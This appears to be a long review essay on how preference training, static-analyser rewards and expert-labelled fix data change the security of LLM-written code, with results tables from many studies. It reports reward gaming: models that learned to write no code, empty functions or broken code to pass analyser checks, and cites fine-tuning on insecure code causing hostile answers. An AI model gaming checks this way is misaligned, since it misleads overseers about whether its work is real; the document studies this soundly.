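Training can also change how secure a model's code is even when it involves no judgement of code. *SoK* (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on text that contained no code. Harmless text increased vulnerabilities by 16% in relative terms, which would turn a rate of 50% into 58%, and toxic text increased them further. If preference training has a similar side effect, it could make code less secure for reasons unrelated to what raters overlook.

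Training on insecure code can also affect a model's behaviour outside coding. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered ordinary coding requests with insecure code and did not disclose the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A control model trained on insecure code that users had requested for a security class did not behave this way. Every example in the main experiment pushed the model toward insecure code, whereas raters who see no difference between a secure and an insecure answer push it toward neither. Ordinary preference data may sometimes favour an insecure answer for being shorter, but it mixes these cases with many good ones, and the experiment does not show that such a mixture would have the same effect.

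### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would start with one fine-tuned model and have it write pairs of answers to a large set of requests, many of them security-sensitive. Ordinary raters would pick the better answer in each pair, with no mention of security. The researchers would then train three copies of the model, using the same method and the same amount of data:

- The "ordinary" copy would learn from the raters' choices.
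- The "corrected" copy would learn from the same pairs, but wherever only one answer was vulnerable, security experts and working attacks would decide the winner.
- The "control" copy would learn from raters' choices about requests that have nothing to do with code.

Comparing the ordinary copy with the starting model would show whether preference training makes code more or less secure overall. The control copy would show how much of that change is a side effect of training. The gap between the ordinary and corrected copies would show how much security is lost because raters miss vulnerabilities.

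The results for each type of flaw would matter more than the total. A separate group of raters could measure how often people notice each flaw. If the mechanism in the previous section is right, the corrected copy should have its largest advantage on flaws people rarely notice. The ordinary copy should become worse than the starting model mainly where the secure version has a visible drawback, such as extra length. If the gap between the two copies were about the same for every flaw, it would have to come from something other than raters missing the flaws.

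The researchers should test every version with functional tests and attacks on the running program, as *BaxBench* does, and then repeat the tests with a security reminder. If the ordinary copy wrote more vulnerable code than the starting model, but the reminder brought it back to the starting model's level, preference training would have made the copy less likely to write secure code by default without removing its ability to do so.

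The experiment would need about 1,500 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable answers from 40% to 45%. That is far more than the number of tasks in SusVibes. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. A company that has saved its models from before and after preference training could start with less work by running the same security tests on both. This would show whether security had changed but wouldn't explain the cause.

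## What happens when a static analyser gives the reward?

When raters call answers A and B equal, the model learns nothing from that comparison in preference training. A static analyser can tell the two apart in moments, and developers can run it on every answer the model writes during training, which would be too expensive with human raters. But the reward covers only flaws the analyser has a rule for, and the analyser does not check whether the code works.

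### How an analyser finds the flaw in answer A

Some analysers only match patterns. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used two of these, Bandit and Semgrep. Bandit parses a Python program into a tree of statements and expressions and searches the tree for risky constructions. Semgrep's rules resemble the code they should match. A rule in either tool could flag A because its second line builds an SQL command with plus signs.

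Other analysers follow data through the program. Their rules list sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where it can do harm. For answer A, the analysis goes like this:

1. `name` is a source because it comes from outside the function.
2. The second line joins `name` to other text, so the analyser marks `query` as untrusted too.
3. The third line passes `query` to `db.execute` as the command. That is a sink, so the analyser reports CWE-89.

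In answer B, `query` is fixed text. The name also reaches `db.execute`, but only as a parameter, which the rule counts as safe.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces REAL, a training method that uses a static analyser built to detect 18 types of weakness. Unlike many analysers, which try to keep false alarms low, this one also reports doubtful cases, to push models toward code that is easy to recognise as safe.

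Developers can use an analyser's reports to select clean answers for fine-tuning, reward them in reinforcement learning, or pair them with flagged answers as preference data.

### PurpCode: rules first, then rewards

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to analyse the security of a request before writing Python code. The analyser was Amazon's CodeGuru, and an Amazon competition for university teams supported the work.

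They started with about 92,000 pieces of code from vulnerability databases, earlier datasets and a model they had asked to break particular security rules. They kept the 7,288 in which CodeGuru confirmed a flaw. Another model then turned these into 69,000 requests likely to produce similar flaws. Flaws that CodeGuru could not detect were therefore unlikely to enter the training data.

In the first training stage, called rule learning, the model received general safety rules with each request, along with an explanation of the weaknesses that might arise and good and bad examples. For a request to load a YAML settings file, the explanation would recommend `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`, which can run commands hidden in the file. The model wrote eight answers, each with a security analysis followed by code. If any passed the automatic checks, the researchers kept one and fine-tuned the model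 on it without the explanation, so the model had to learn to recall the relevant rule by itself.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, on four kinds of task:

| Task | Number | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Requests likely to produce vulnerable code | 78,000 | CodeGuru finds no flaw of medium or higher severity |
| Ordinary programming | 46,000 | The code passes functional tests |
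| Basic security questions | 11,000 | A judging model finds a proper answer, not a needless refusal |
| Requests for help with attacks | 8,000 | A judging model finds no harmful help |

### Why the model stopped writing code

At first, Liu and colleagues gave each answer to a security task a reward of 1 if CodeGuru found no flaw and 0 if it found one. An answer with no code has no flaws, so it always earned 1, while a real attempt earned 1 only some of the time. The model learned that the safest way to earn the reward was to write no code.

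Giving every refusal 0 would have caused a different problem, because some requests should be refused. One example asks for a program that sends email and insists that the program ignore security. The researchers also considered a refusal better than vulnerable code. They settled on a reward of 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code.

The effect depends on how good the model already is. Suppose it answers one request four times, with one secure program, one refusal and two vulnerable programs. The GRPO formula gives the secure program an advantage of 1.21, the refusal 0.77 and each vulnerable program -0.99, so training encourages the refusal, though less than the secure program. If the model instead writes three secure programs and one refusal, each secure program gets 0.58 and the refusal gets -1.73. On average, attempting the task gets a higher reward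 than refusing only if the attempt has more than an 80% chance of being secure.

That threshold is demanding for a flaw like log injection, which models rarely avoid. The other tasks probably helped keep refusals rare, because a model that refuses an ordinary programming task gets no reward. Needless refusals did not become common. The researchers wrote 589 harmless requests that contain security-related words, and the share that a 14-billion-parameter model answered with code that CodeGuru classified as secure rose from 83.9% before training to 97.3% after it.

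### What PurpCode achieved

The main model, PurpCode-32B, wrote secure code in 80.8% of answers on CyberSecEval. Qwen3-235B, the best of the other models tested, scored 72.3%. On prompts that rival university teams had written to make an earlier PurpCode model fail, PurpCode-32B scored 77.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57.3%. CodeGuru, the analyser that gave the reward, also graded both tests.

The 14-billion-parameter model shows what each stage contributed, and how much the results depend on the judge:

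| Test | Judge | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Rival teams' prompts | CodeGuru | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval (Python) | Tests that run the code, plus CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

CodeLMSec is scored with CodeQL, which was not used in the reward, so the 44-point gain there shows that the model had learned more than how to satisfy CodeGuru. But CodeQL is also a static analyser, and reinforcement learning brought no improvement on CWEval, where the code also has to work. CWEval's scores move in steps of four points, which suggests that it has only 25 Python tasks. A test that small could easily miss a modest gain, though it would be very unlikely to miss one as large as the gain on CodeLMSec.

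One possible reason is that code earns reward on the security tasks for having no reported flaws, whether or not it works. Liu and colleagues describe functional tests only for the ordinary programming tasks. General programming ability hardly changed, rising slightly on one benchmark and falling slightly on another. But a model can write working code for ordinary tasks and still get the harder, more secure method wrong.

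### Adding functional tests to the same task

In an early version of REAL, Yao and colleagues rewarded only a clean report from the analyser, and their model also learned to produce empty code or nothing but comments. They solved this by adding functional tests to every task. The analyser's score is 1 or 0, the functional score is the fraction of tests passed, and the reward is the average of the two. Code that does not run gets -1.

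Here is what the two reward schemes would give several answers to the request for `find_user`, assuming that the analyser flags only A:

| Answer | REAL | PurpCode's security tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A, which pastes the name into the command | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, which passes the name as a parameter | 1 | 1 |
| B without its comma, which crashes | -1 | 1 |
| A function that always returns an empty list | 0.5 | 1 |

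REAL gives the useless function and the vulnerable one the same score, but it scores a working version of B highest. It also penalises a crash more heavily than an SQL injection, which could discourage a model from trying a secure method it often gets wrong.

In practice, the combined reward worked well on database tasks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 339 of them and tested it on another 85:

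| Reward | Code works | Analyser finds no flaw | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Functional tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The second row shows that training on functional tests alone turned a model that usually wrote something like B into one that nearly always wrote something like A. The share of clean answers also fell in two smaller models, from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%. Pasting values into the command may be an easier way to pass the tests. The analyser also flags doubtful cases, so fewer answers may be vulnerable than it reports, but false alarms are unlikely to explain a fall this large. On a broader set of tasks, the 7B model's share of clean answers fell only from 39% to 35%, so the damage depends heavily on the type of flaw.

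During training with both signals, the models usually passed the analyser before they passed the tests. In one example, the smallest model at first pasted user input into its query and joined two conditions with AND where the task required OR. It switched to query parameters fairly early and changed AND to OR later. Switching to parameters is the same change in every task, while getting the query right requires understanding each request.

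A model learns nothing from a security reward that gives every answer the same score. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles, with 60% of the reward for function and 40% for a clean Bandit report. The function score included partial credit for valid syntax, running without errors and printing something. In a pilot that tested each version of the model on 20 prompts, all the code was clean under Bandit. But the best version passed at least one functional test on only one prompt (5%), and the other versions passed none. The code had been just as clean before reinforcement learning, because puzzles about arithmetic and text rarely require dangerous operations. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that the security reward made no difference in their evaluation and that 20 prompts are too few for firm conclusions.

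### Preference pairs from manufactured flaws

An analyser can also choose the winner in each preference pair, as a rater would. In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) first had to find requests that would produce flaws, because only about 0.7% of those in an ordinary training set did. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to combine ordinary requests with situations in which a particular weakness might occur. The model they wanted to improve answered these requests, and an analyser picked out the vulnerable answers. The same model then tried to repair each one, given a description of the flaw, and the analyser picked out the clean repairs. In each pair, the clean repair is preferred to the vulnerable original.

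Two independent answers often contain the same flaw, which leaves no secure answer to prefer. ProSec avoids this problem by telling the model what is wrong so that it produces a secure version. The two versions also probably share much of their code, so the training signal comes mostly from the repair.

Pairs like these can teach a model to add security repairs where they aren't needed. If a function that cleans text for web pages appears only in preferred answers, the model may start adding it to programs that just print to the screen. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second set of pairs, which use the original, ordinary requests and mark the ordinary answer as preferred over the one with the security repair.

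Training on both sets reduced the share of vulnerable code from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B, and slightly improved results on general programming tests. The second set of pairs was needed to preserve general programming ability. When the researchers kept only a tenth of it, the vulnerability rate fell to about 6%, but Phi-3-mini's general programming score fell from 42.8% to 15.3%. Choosing a model by its security result alone would therefore have favoured this one, even though it had largely lost the ability to program.

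### Flaws the reward cannot reach

CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python, and MITRE's catalogue lists more than 900 weaknesses. The number of insecure programs an analyser flags is a better guide than these totals. Lunghi and colleagues measured this for Semgrep and Bandit on programs that worked but had failed an independent security check.

On SecEvalPlus, a set of tasks based on MITRE's Top 25, the two analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 32% of the exploitable applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. On RiskyPy, a set of tasks selected because they set off analysers, the two analysers flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs. A model that learned to avoid every warning from these analysers could therefore write much safer code on RiskyPy while still writing about 94% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus.

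Missing authorisation is hard for an analyser to detect because no dangerous value reaches a dangerous call. MITRE's example, which looks up an employee's record without checking who is asking, uses a parameterised query and would pass a rule against SQL injection. If the model wrote four such answers and only one checked permissions, all four would earn the same security reward. The same problem arises with other design flaws, such as a password-reset link that never expires. The code may involve no risky function, and an analyser would need a rule that the link should expire.

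*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* gives two practical objections to using a static analyser for the reward. Many analysers, especially for C and C++, need code that compiles, but assistants often write a single function that refers to code elsewhere and won't compile on its own. Thorough analysers such as CodeQL are also slow, and reinforcement learning can require thousands of verdicts at every step.

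Slow analysis is easier to fix than the need for compilable code. CodeGuru spends much of its time starting up, so Liu and colleagues submitted many answers together, as if they were files in one project, and could then check thousands in less than a minute. The need for compilable code matters less in Python, the language of both PurpCode and REAL.

An analyser-based reward also penalises the model for false alarms, which a programmer could ignore. On RiskyPy, 39% to 52% of the working programs that the analysers flagged were safe, according to a judging model. These figures are rough, because two experienced engineers who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33.

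Lunghi and colleagues found a case of such damage on BaxBench. BaxBench applications must accept connections from other machines, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. The researchers showed models the warning while the models were writing code, and told them to follow it only if it did not conflict with the task. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, so nobody could reach the application. This experiment did not involve training. Training with the same rule would encourage a model even more strongly to remove the setting, since no instruction could cancel the penalty.

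### When the analyser also gives the grade

REAL's final scores come from the same analyser that supplied its rewards. ProSec selected its training pairs with the analyser from CyberSecEval and then used CyberSecEval as its security test. Both tests therefore used new requests but judged the code by the same analyser rules as in training. A model that had learned to write flaws in a form the analyser misses would have improved its score as much as one that had learned to avoid them.

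Yao and colleagues trained a second set of models with security tests instead of the analyser. On the broader set of tasks, 61.6% of the analyser-trained 7B model's answers worked and were clean according to the analyser, against 31.7% for the test-trained one. This measure favours the model trained with the analyser. But that model also wrote working code more often (76% against 63%), and that result doesn't depend on the analyser.

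Many benchmarks test whether code is secure but not whether it works. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) lists several early ones that judge security with CodeQL or another detector, which would find no weaknesses in a program that does nothing.

Three re-evaluations each checked the same code in several ways. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) examined three methods on Python tasks that come with functional and security tests. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder is the fine-tuning method from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, and PromSec keeps rewriting the prompt until Bandit reports no problems in the code.

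| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure according to Bandit | Passed functional and security tests | Did not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

Tessa and colleagues say CodeQL overestimates security by 7 to 22 times. That exaggerates the analyser's error, because the tests also require the code to work, which CodeQL was never meant to check. The table has no figures for the original models, so it can't show whether the methods made them better or worse. It does show that a method can reach 98.5% on an analyser while most of its programs are broken.

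Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, did include the original models. When they applied PromSec to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of programs with no warnings from Bandit rose from 75% to 85%, and the share with none from Bearer, another analyser, rose from 64% to 73%. But the share that passed all the functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed the tests and had no warnings from any of three analysers fell from 32% to 24%, so the method made the model worse overall.

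Dai and colleagues also examined how working but insecure programs became "secure" but broken. With DeepSeek-Coder, the main reason under all four methods they tested was that the vulnerable code was missing, along with the feature it provided. This explained 60% to 92% of cases. In a separate sample they checked by hand, CodeQL missed 19 of 21 vulnerable programs.

In the most recent re-evaluation, Lunghi and colleagues tried four ways of giving an analyser's findings to three models as they wrote or repaired code for RiskyPy. The share of programs that worked and had no analyser warnings rose significantly in all 12 combinations, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When a judging model decided which programs were secure instead, only two of the 12 changes were significant, both gains for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The other ten ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 9. With 73 tasks, the test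 could have missed small improvements, but not ones as large as those measured with the analysers.

These methods differ from reinforcement learning with an analyser, because several do not train the model at all and only some check whether the code works. REAL's functional tests should prevent the worst outcome, in which the model deletes the feature, but the model could still keep the feature and write the flaw in a form that the analyser misses.

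Grading with a second analyser is only a partly independent check. Semgrep and Bandit have rules for many of the same dangerous Python functions, and Lunghi and colleagues found that the two tools' warnings rose and fell together. A different kind of check, such as a security test, is more likely to reveal when the score has improved but the code is no more secure.

### Where an analyser's reward is most useful

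An analyser costs far less per answer than human raters. It also produces the same result for the same code every time, and reports which rule the code broke and on which line. A developer who sees the reward rising can check which warnings have disappeared and read some of the code that used to trigger them.

Training with an analyser can also reduce the need to repair generated code. Xu and colleagues compared their trained Phi-3-mini with the original model plus an analyser that sent flagged code back for repair. The original model needed up to five rounds of repair per request to come close to the trained model's vulnerability rate. With up to ten rounds, its rate was 19.4%, lower than the trained model's 25.0%, but programmers waiting for a suggestion might not accept the delay.

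Results depend heavily on the kind of repair a rule requires. One Semgrep rule warns about unsafe reading of XML data, which the programmer can usually fix by switching to a safer library. When Lunghi and colleagues gave this warning to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, it produced a working, secure program in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in only two. Another rule warns about `eval`, which runs text as code, and replacing it often means restructuring the program. DeepSeek managed this in 21 of 33 cases without breaking anything. The older Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in only 2 of 63 cases and broke the program in 23.

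A check for SQL injection suits an analyser's reward because the secure version is a small, standard change that rarely conflicts with the request. The rule against accepting outside connections would wrongly penalise the many servers that have to accept them. Developers could leave such rules out of the reward, or apply them only to tasks where someone has confirmed that the program does not need the forbidden behaviour.

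## What can security experts' labels add?

A security expert can notice a missing permission check, which ordinary raters tend to overlook and analysers have trouble detecting. Developers can get expert labels by paying specialists to judge the model's answers, or by using the records that software projects keep when maintainers fix a known vulnerability. Each record includes the code before and after the fix. Specialists can judge exactly the kind of code the model produces, but each judgment costs money. The records are free and plentiful, but they cover code that people wrote, and the maintainers did not intend them as training data.

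### Human verdicts on a model's code

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* compares human labels with the results of two static analysers on 1,080 programs. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own code. Each task carried a risk of one particular type of weakness. One trained reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and another independently checked one program per task. The reviewers were a doctoral student and a master's student, and a faculty expert settled any disagreement they could not resolve. Experienced security engineers might have caught more.

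The reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the programs and judged 61% secure. Semgrep passed 60%, almost the same share, and CodeQL passed 80%. But the analysers often passed the wrong programs:

| | Semgrep | CodeQL | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs flagged | 54% | 34% | 30% |
| Warnings that were correct | 52% | 67% | 76% |

According to the paper, Semgrep matched the human verdict on 65% of the programs and CodeQL on 61%. A tool that labeled every program secure would also have matched on 61%. The figures in the table imply rates of about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, so it is unclear which tool matched the human verdict more often. Either way, a reward based on Semgrep would have missed 46% of the vulnerable programs, and one based on CodeQL would have missed 66%.

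One program that both tools passed is supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on its own site. An attacker can write an address that starts with the site's name, followed by an @ sign and the attacker's domain. The program may accept the address because of how it starts, but a browser treats everything before the @ as a username and opens the attacker's site. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, but it found and fixed the flaw once the researchers mentioned the risk of unsafe redirects. A short expert comment can therefore be more useful than a label of secure or insecure.

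The reviewers checked each program for only one type of weakness, so a model trained on their labels could learn to favour a program that avoids SQL injection but contains a hard-coded password.

### How often experts agree, and what their time costs

The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The reviewers probably agreed so often partly because they only had to judge whether one named weakness was present.

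Agreement is lower on broader questions. For *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), two reviewers judged whether AI agents' security repairs had silently failed. They agreed on 54 of 60 cases, a kappa of 0.74. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares two earlier audits of BigVul, a widely used dataset of vulnerable C and C++ functions. The audits agreed on 77% of the 70 functions they shared, compared with 49% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.55. One audit assessed whether each function was vulnerable and the other whether its label was accurate, which may explain some of the disagreement. But a model trained on one audit's verdicts would be wrong about many of these functions according to the other.

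Expert labelling is also slow. In *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) needed about 80 person-hours to label 161 lines in 40 commits (recorded changes to a project's code), or about two hours per commit. Each CodePrefBench pair took about 23 minutes of combined work.

Experienced specialists tend to check only small samples. *VICBench* (2026) traces 100 vulnerabilities to the commits that introduced them. A security engineer with 16 years of experience reviewed 11 of these and confirmed them all, but with a sample this small, as many as 24% of the dataset's labels could plausibly be wrong.

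### What a fix proves

In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) compare what different kinds of evidence establish. A "vulnerable" label shows only that someone believed the code was vulnerable. A fix shows that a developer with authority over the project changed the code to address a flaw, but not that every changed line matters for security. A working attack shows that someone can trigger the flaw, at least in the tested environment. No public attack exists for 78.9% of CVEs, so most large datasets rely on fixes.

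The usual method is to collect commits that fix known vulnerabilities and label every function they changed as vulnerable before the commit and secure after it. Zhang and Chen show how this can mislabel functions, using a commit to the compression library zstd. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. Only one was vulnerable, because it could write past the end of its output buffer. The changes to the other three only added debugging messages. A model trained on those three pairs would learn that debugging messages make code secure.

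Such mistakes are common. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, report how often people confirmed the "vulnerable" labels in samples from several datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | People chose the commits, and every changed function got a label | 24% |
| BigVul | Every function changed by a fix | 25% |
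| DiverseVul | Every function changed by a fix | 60% |
| PrimeVul, first rule | The only function changed by a fix | 86% |
| PrimeVul, second rule | Descriptions in a vulnerability database | 92% |
| SVEN | People checked each function | 94% |

Auditors disagree about these rates too. Risse and colleagues confirmed 47% of the labels they sampled from Devign, 39% from BigVul and 65% from DiverseVul. But in both audits, most of the BigVul labels checked were wrong.

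Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to get cleaner labels without checking every function by hand. They merged four existing datasets, removed duplicates and labeled a function vulnerable if it met either of two criteria. The first is that a security fix changed only that function. The second relies on the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts at the American standards agency NIST add information about CVEs. The database's description must name the function, or name its file if the fix changed no other function in that file. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions covering 140 types of weakness, while SVEN's hand-checked dataset has 803 covering nine.

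Both rules favour flaws that maintainers fixed in one place. If a fix adds permission checks to several functions and the database names none of them, PrimeVul may leave the flaw out. The labels are more accurate, but the dataset probably has fewer of the context-dependent flaws that raters and analysers also miss.

Newer datasets use language models to clean up the labels. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CleanVul, which has a model score each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it is to fix a vulnerability. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent rebuild old versions of the software and attack the labelled functions. The agent checked 35,849 functions from BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. It confirmed 57% of the labels, rejected 19% and could not settle the rest.

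### Training on code before and after a fix

The hand-checked SVEN dataset was made for a training method also called SVEN. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that the method raised one model's share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) also tested whether the code worked. On one cross-site scripting task, SVEN raised the share of secure answers from 22.8% to 100%, but the share that were both secure and working fell from 18% to 4%.

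SafeCoder, the method from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, collects its pairs automatically. The researchers started with 145 million GitHub commits, searched the commit messages for security-related words and discarded large changes, which left about 150,000 commits. CodeQL could analyse the code for about 25,000 of these. In 1,211 cases it reported a vulnerability before the commit and none of that type afterwards. After removing excess examples of two common weaknesses and cleaning the data, the researchers had 465 examples, and they added SVEN's to these.

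Each new example needs both a maintainer's fix and confirmation from CodeQL. This requirement excludes many irrelevant changes, but it also excludes fixes for flaws CodeQL cannot detect, such as many missing permission checks.

GPT-4 then wrote a request that both versions of the code would satisfy. In one example, the request is for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The two versions are identical except that the vulnerable one creates a 1,024-bit key and the secure one creates a 2,048-bit key, the recommended minimum.

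SafeCoder compares the two versions and gives each token a mask value, `m`, which is 1 if the token differs between them and 0 if it doesn't. `P` is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the request and the code so far. The training losses are

```
secure version:      loss = - sum of m × log(P)
vulnerable version:  loss = - sum of m × log(1 - P)
```

Suppose `2048` and `1024` are each a single token, and the model gives `2048` a probability of 30% and `1024` a probability of 60%. The losses are 1.20 for the secure version and 0.92 for the vulnerable one. If training raises the probability of `2048` to 90% and lowers that of `1024` to 5%, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.05. Code that appears in both versions has a mask of 0, so it adds nothing to either loss. SafeCoder mixes these examples with ordinary requests and trains on those in the usual way, so that the model keeps its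 other abilities.

The researchers also trained models with parts of the method removed and measured the share of programs without the target flaw:

| | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without the mask | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Without training against vulnerable versions | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Without the newly collected examples | 74.1% | 69.2% |

The new examples made the biggest difference, mainly because SVEN's data covers few types of weakness. The mask added 11 to 12 percentage points. CodeQL graded these programs too, so the scores may be too high.

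### Why it helps to mark the faulty lines

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* uses localised preference optimisation, which applies the same kind of mask to preference training so that the few tokens that matter for security are not lost in a long answer. GPT-4o wrote the secure and vulnerable versions, and analysers helped it correct the secure ones, so no expert labelled the pairs. But the method would work the same way with pairs from experts.

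The training loss has two parts:

```
D = β × [ (sum of m × log(P) over the secure version) / its length
        - (sum of m × log(P) over the vulnerable version) / its length ]

loss = - log σ(D - γ) - α × (sum of (1 - m) × log(P) over the secure version)
```

`D` measures how strongly the model favours the secure tokens over the vulnerable ones, and β sets the scale. The function σ converts a number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The first part of the loss pushes `D` above a margin, γ. The second part, weighted by α, trains the model to reproduce the rest of the secure program.

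The researchers tested the importance of each part on StarCoder2-7B, using one benchmark for security and another for whether the code works:

| Training | Programs with analyser warnings | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Full method | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Without the mask | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the second part of the loss | 8.0% | 27.4% |

Removing the mask nearly tripled the share of programs with warnings. Removing the second part of the loss produced the model with the best security score in the table and the worst coding ability. This is the failure mentioned earlier, in which the model writes incoherent code that analysers can count as secure. Some of the code was not valid Python. The researchers tried to exclude invalid programs from the final scores, but that would not remove programs that were valid but useless.

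Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning with a method called SRCode. They started with vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 repair them. They used CodeQL and some manual checks to confirm the repairs. After fine-tuning on tasks built from this data, the model being trained wrote new answers, and a teacher model marked the tokens that protect against an attack. Each token's reward is

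```
reward = score from the reward model
         + α      if the token is part of a protection
         + G / L  if the answer contains a vulnerability
```

`G` is a negative number based on how many vulnerabilities the answer has and how serious they are, and `L` is the number of tokens. If `G` is -2 and the answer has 200 tokens, every token loses 0.01. The method rewards specific protective tokens but spreads the penalty over the whole answer, without identifying the faulty line. It might also encourage unnecessary protections, because it gives each protective token a bonus.

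Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote code that was both secure and working on 28.9% of CWEval's C and C++ tasks before training and 32.7% after fine-tuning. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 30.8%, while adding reinforcement learning with token rewards raised it to 38.5%. The scores are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests that there are 52 tasks and that the model succeeded on about four more with token rewards than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher model's knowledge also limits what the model can learn.

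In the same test, training the model with SafeCoder lowered the rate to 19.2%, and training with the dataset from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* lowered it to 23.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that dataset because it contains only Python. SafeCoder's data includes other languages, and its result adds to the evidence that security training can break code.

Marking lines increases both the benefit of accurate labels and the harm of bad ones. A mask made by comparing the two versions of zstd would focus the training on the debugging messages in three of the four functions. An expert could mark only the lines that matter, but that work took Tran and colleagues two hours per commit.

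### Can ordinary programmers choose the safe line?

Programmers without security training might be able to supply some of these labels if software showed them where the important choices are. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding assistant that highlights the points where a different token would significantly change the program. The user can open a list of alternatives, read a short explanation of each, and pick one. The assistant then rewrites the code that follows. At a password-hashing step, for example, it might offer `scrypt`, which is designed to slow down attacks, in place of an ordinary hash function.

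Eighteen programmers, most of them students, did two tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. The researchers did not tell them to focus on security. The participants' code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HILDE and 3.89 without it, or 31% fewer with HILDE. Participants deliberately fixed a security problem 42 times, 71% of them while using HILDE. They also took about twice as long with HILDE to consider each suggestion before accepting it.

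One task was to open a file only if it was inside a permitted folder. With HILDE, participants often chose a function that stops a path from climbing out of the folder, but none chose the one that also follows symbolic links. A link inside the folder can point to a file anywhere on the computer, so their code was still vulnerable. One participant using the ordinary assistant fixed this flaw after reading the documentation.

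A company could collect people's choices in a system like HILDE as preference data, although HILDE did not train a model on them. Each choice would point to a specific place in the code, and the explanations would help raters who could not spot the problem themselves. The symbolic links show the limit of this approach, because raters would still choose from options a model had written and explained.

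### Flaws without a label

Fix records cover only vulnerabilities that someone has found and repaired, so they miss new kinds of flaws and old ones that nobody has noticed. The best-known datasets also consist mainly of C and C++ code, so a model trained on them learns little about permission checks in a Python web application.

Expert information may not keep up with the number of reported vulnerabilities. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST announced that it would prioritize entries in its vulnerability database by risk. PrimeVul's more accurate rule depends on that database, so similar datasets may have less expert information about lower-risk flaws.

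Experts also struggle to judge context-dependent flaws when they see only part of a program. Risse and colleagues found that people can almost never tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable. Showing the expert the whole project would help, but the review would take many more hours. It would be quicker for the expert to write down what the verdict depends on, such as "secure only if the caller has checked permissions", but the training methods described here accept only a secure version and a vulnerable one.

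## Can another model see what human raters miss?

A security expert can take hours to review code that a language model reads in seconds. Developers can use the model as a critic that points out problems to a human rater, who still makes the choice. They can also use it as a judge in place of the rater, and its verdict can serve as the reward in training.

### A critic for human raters

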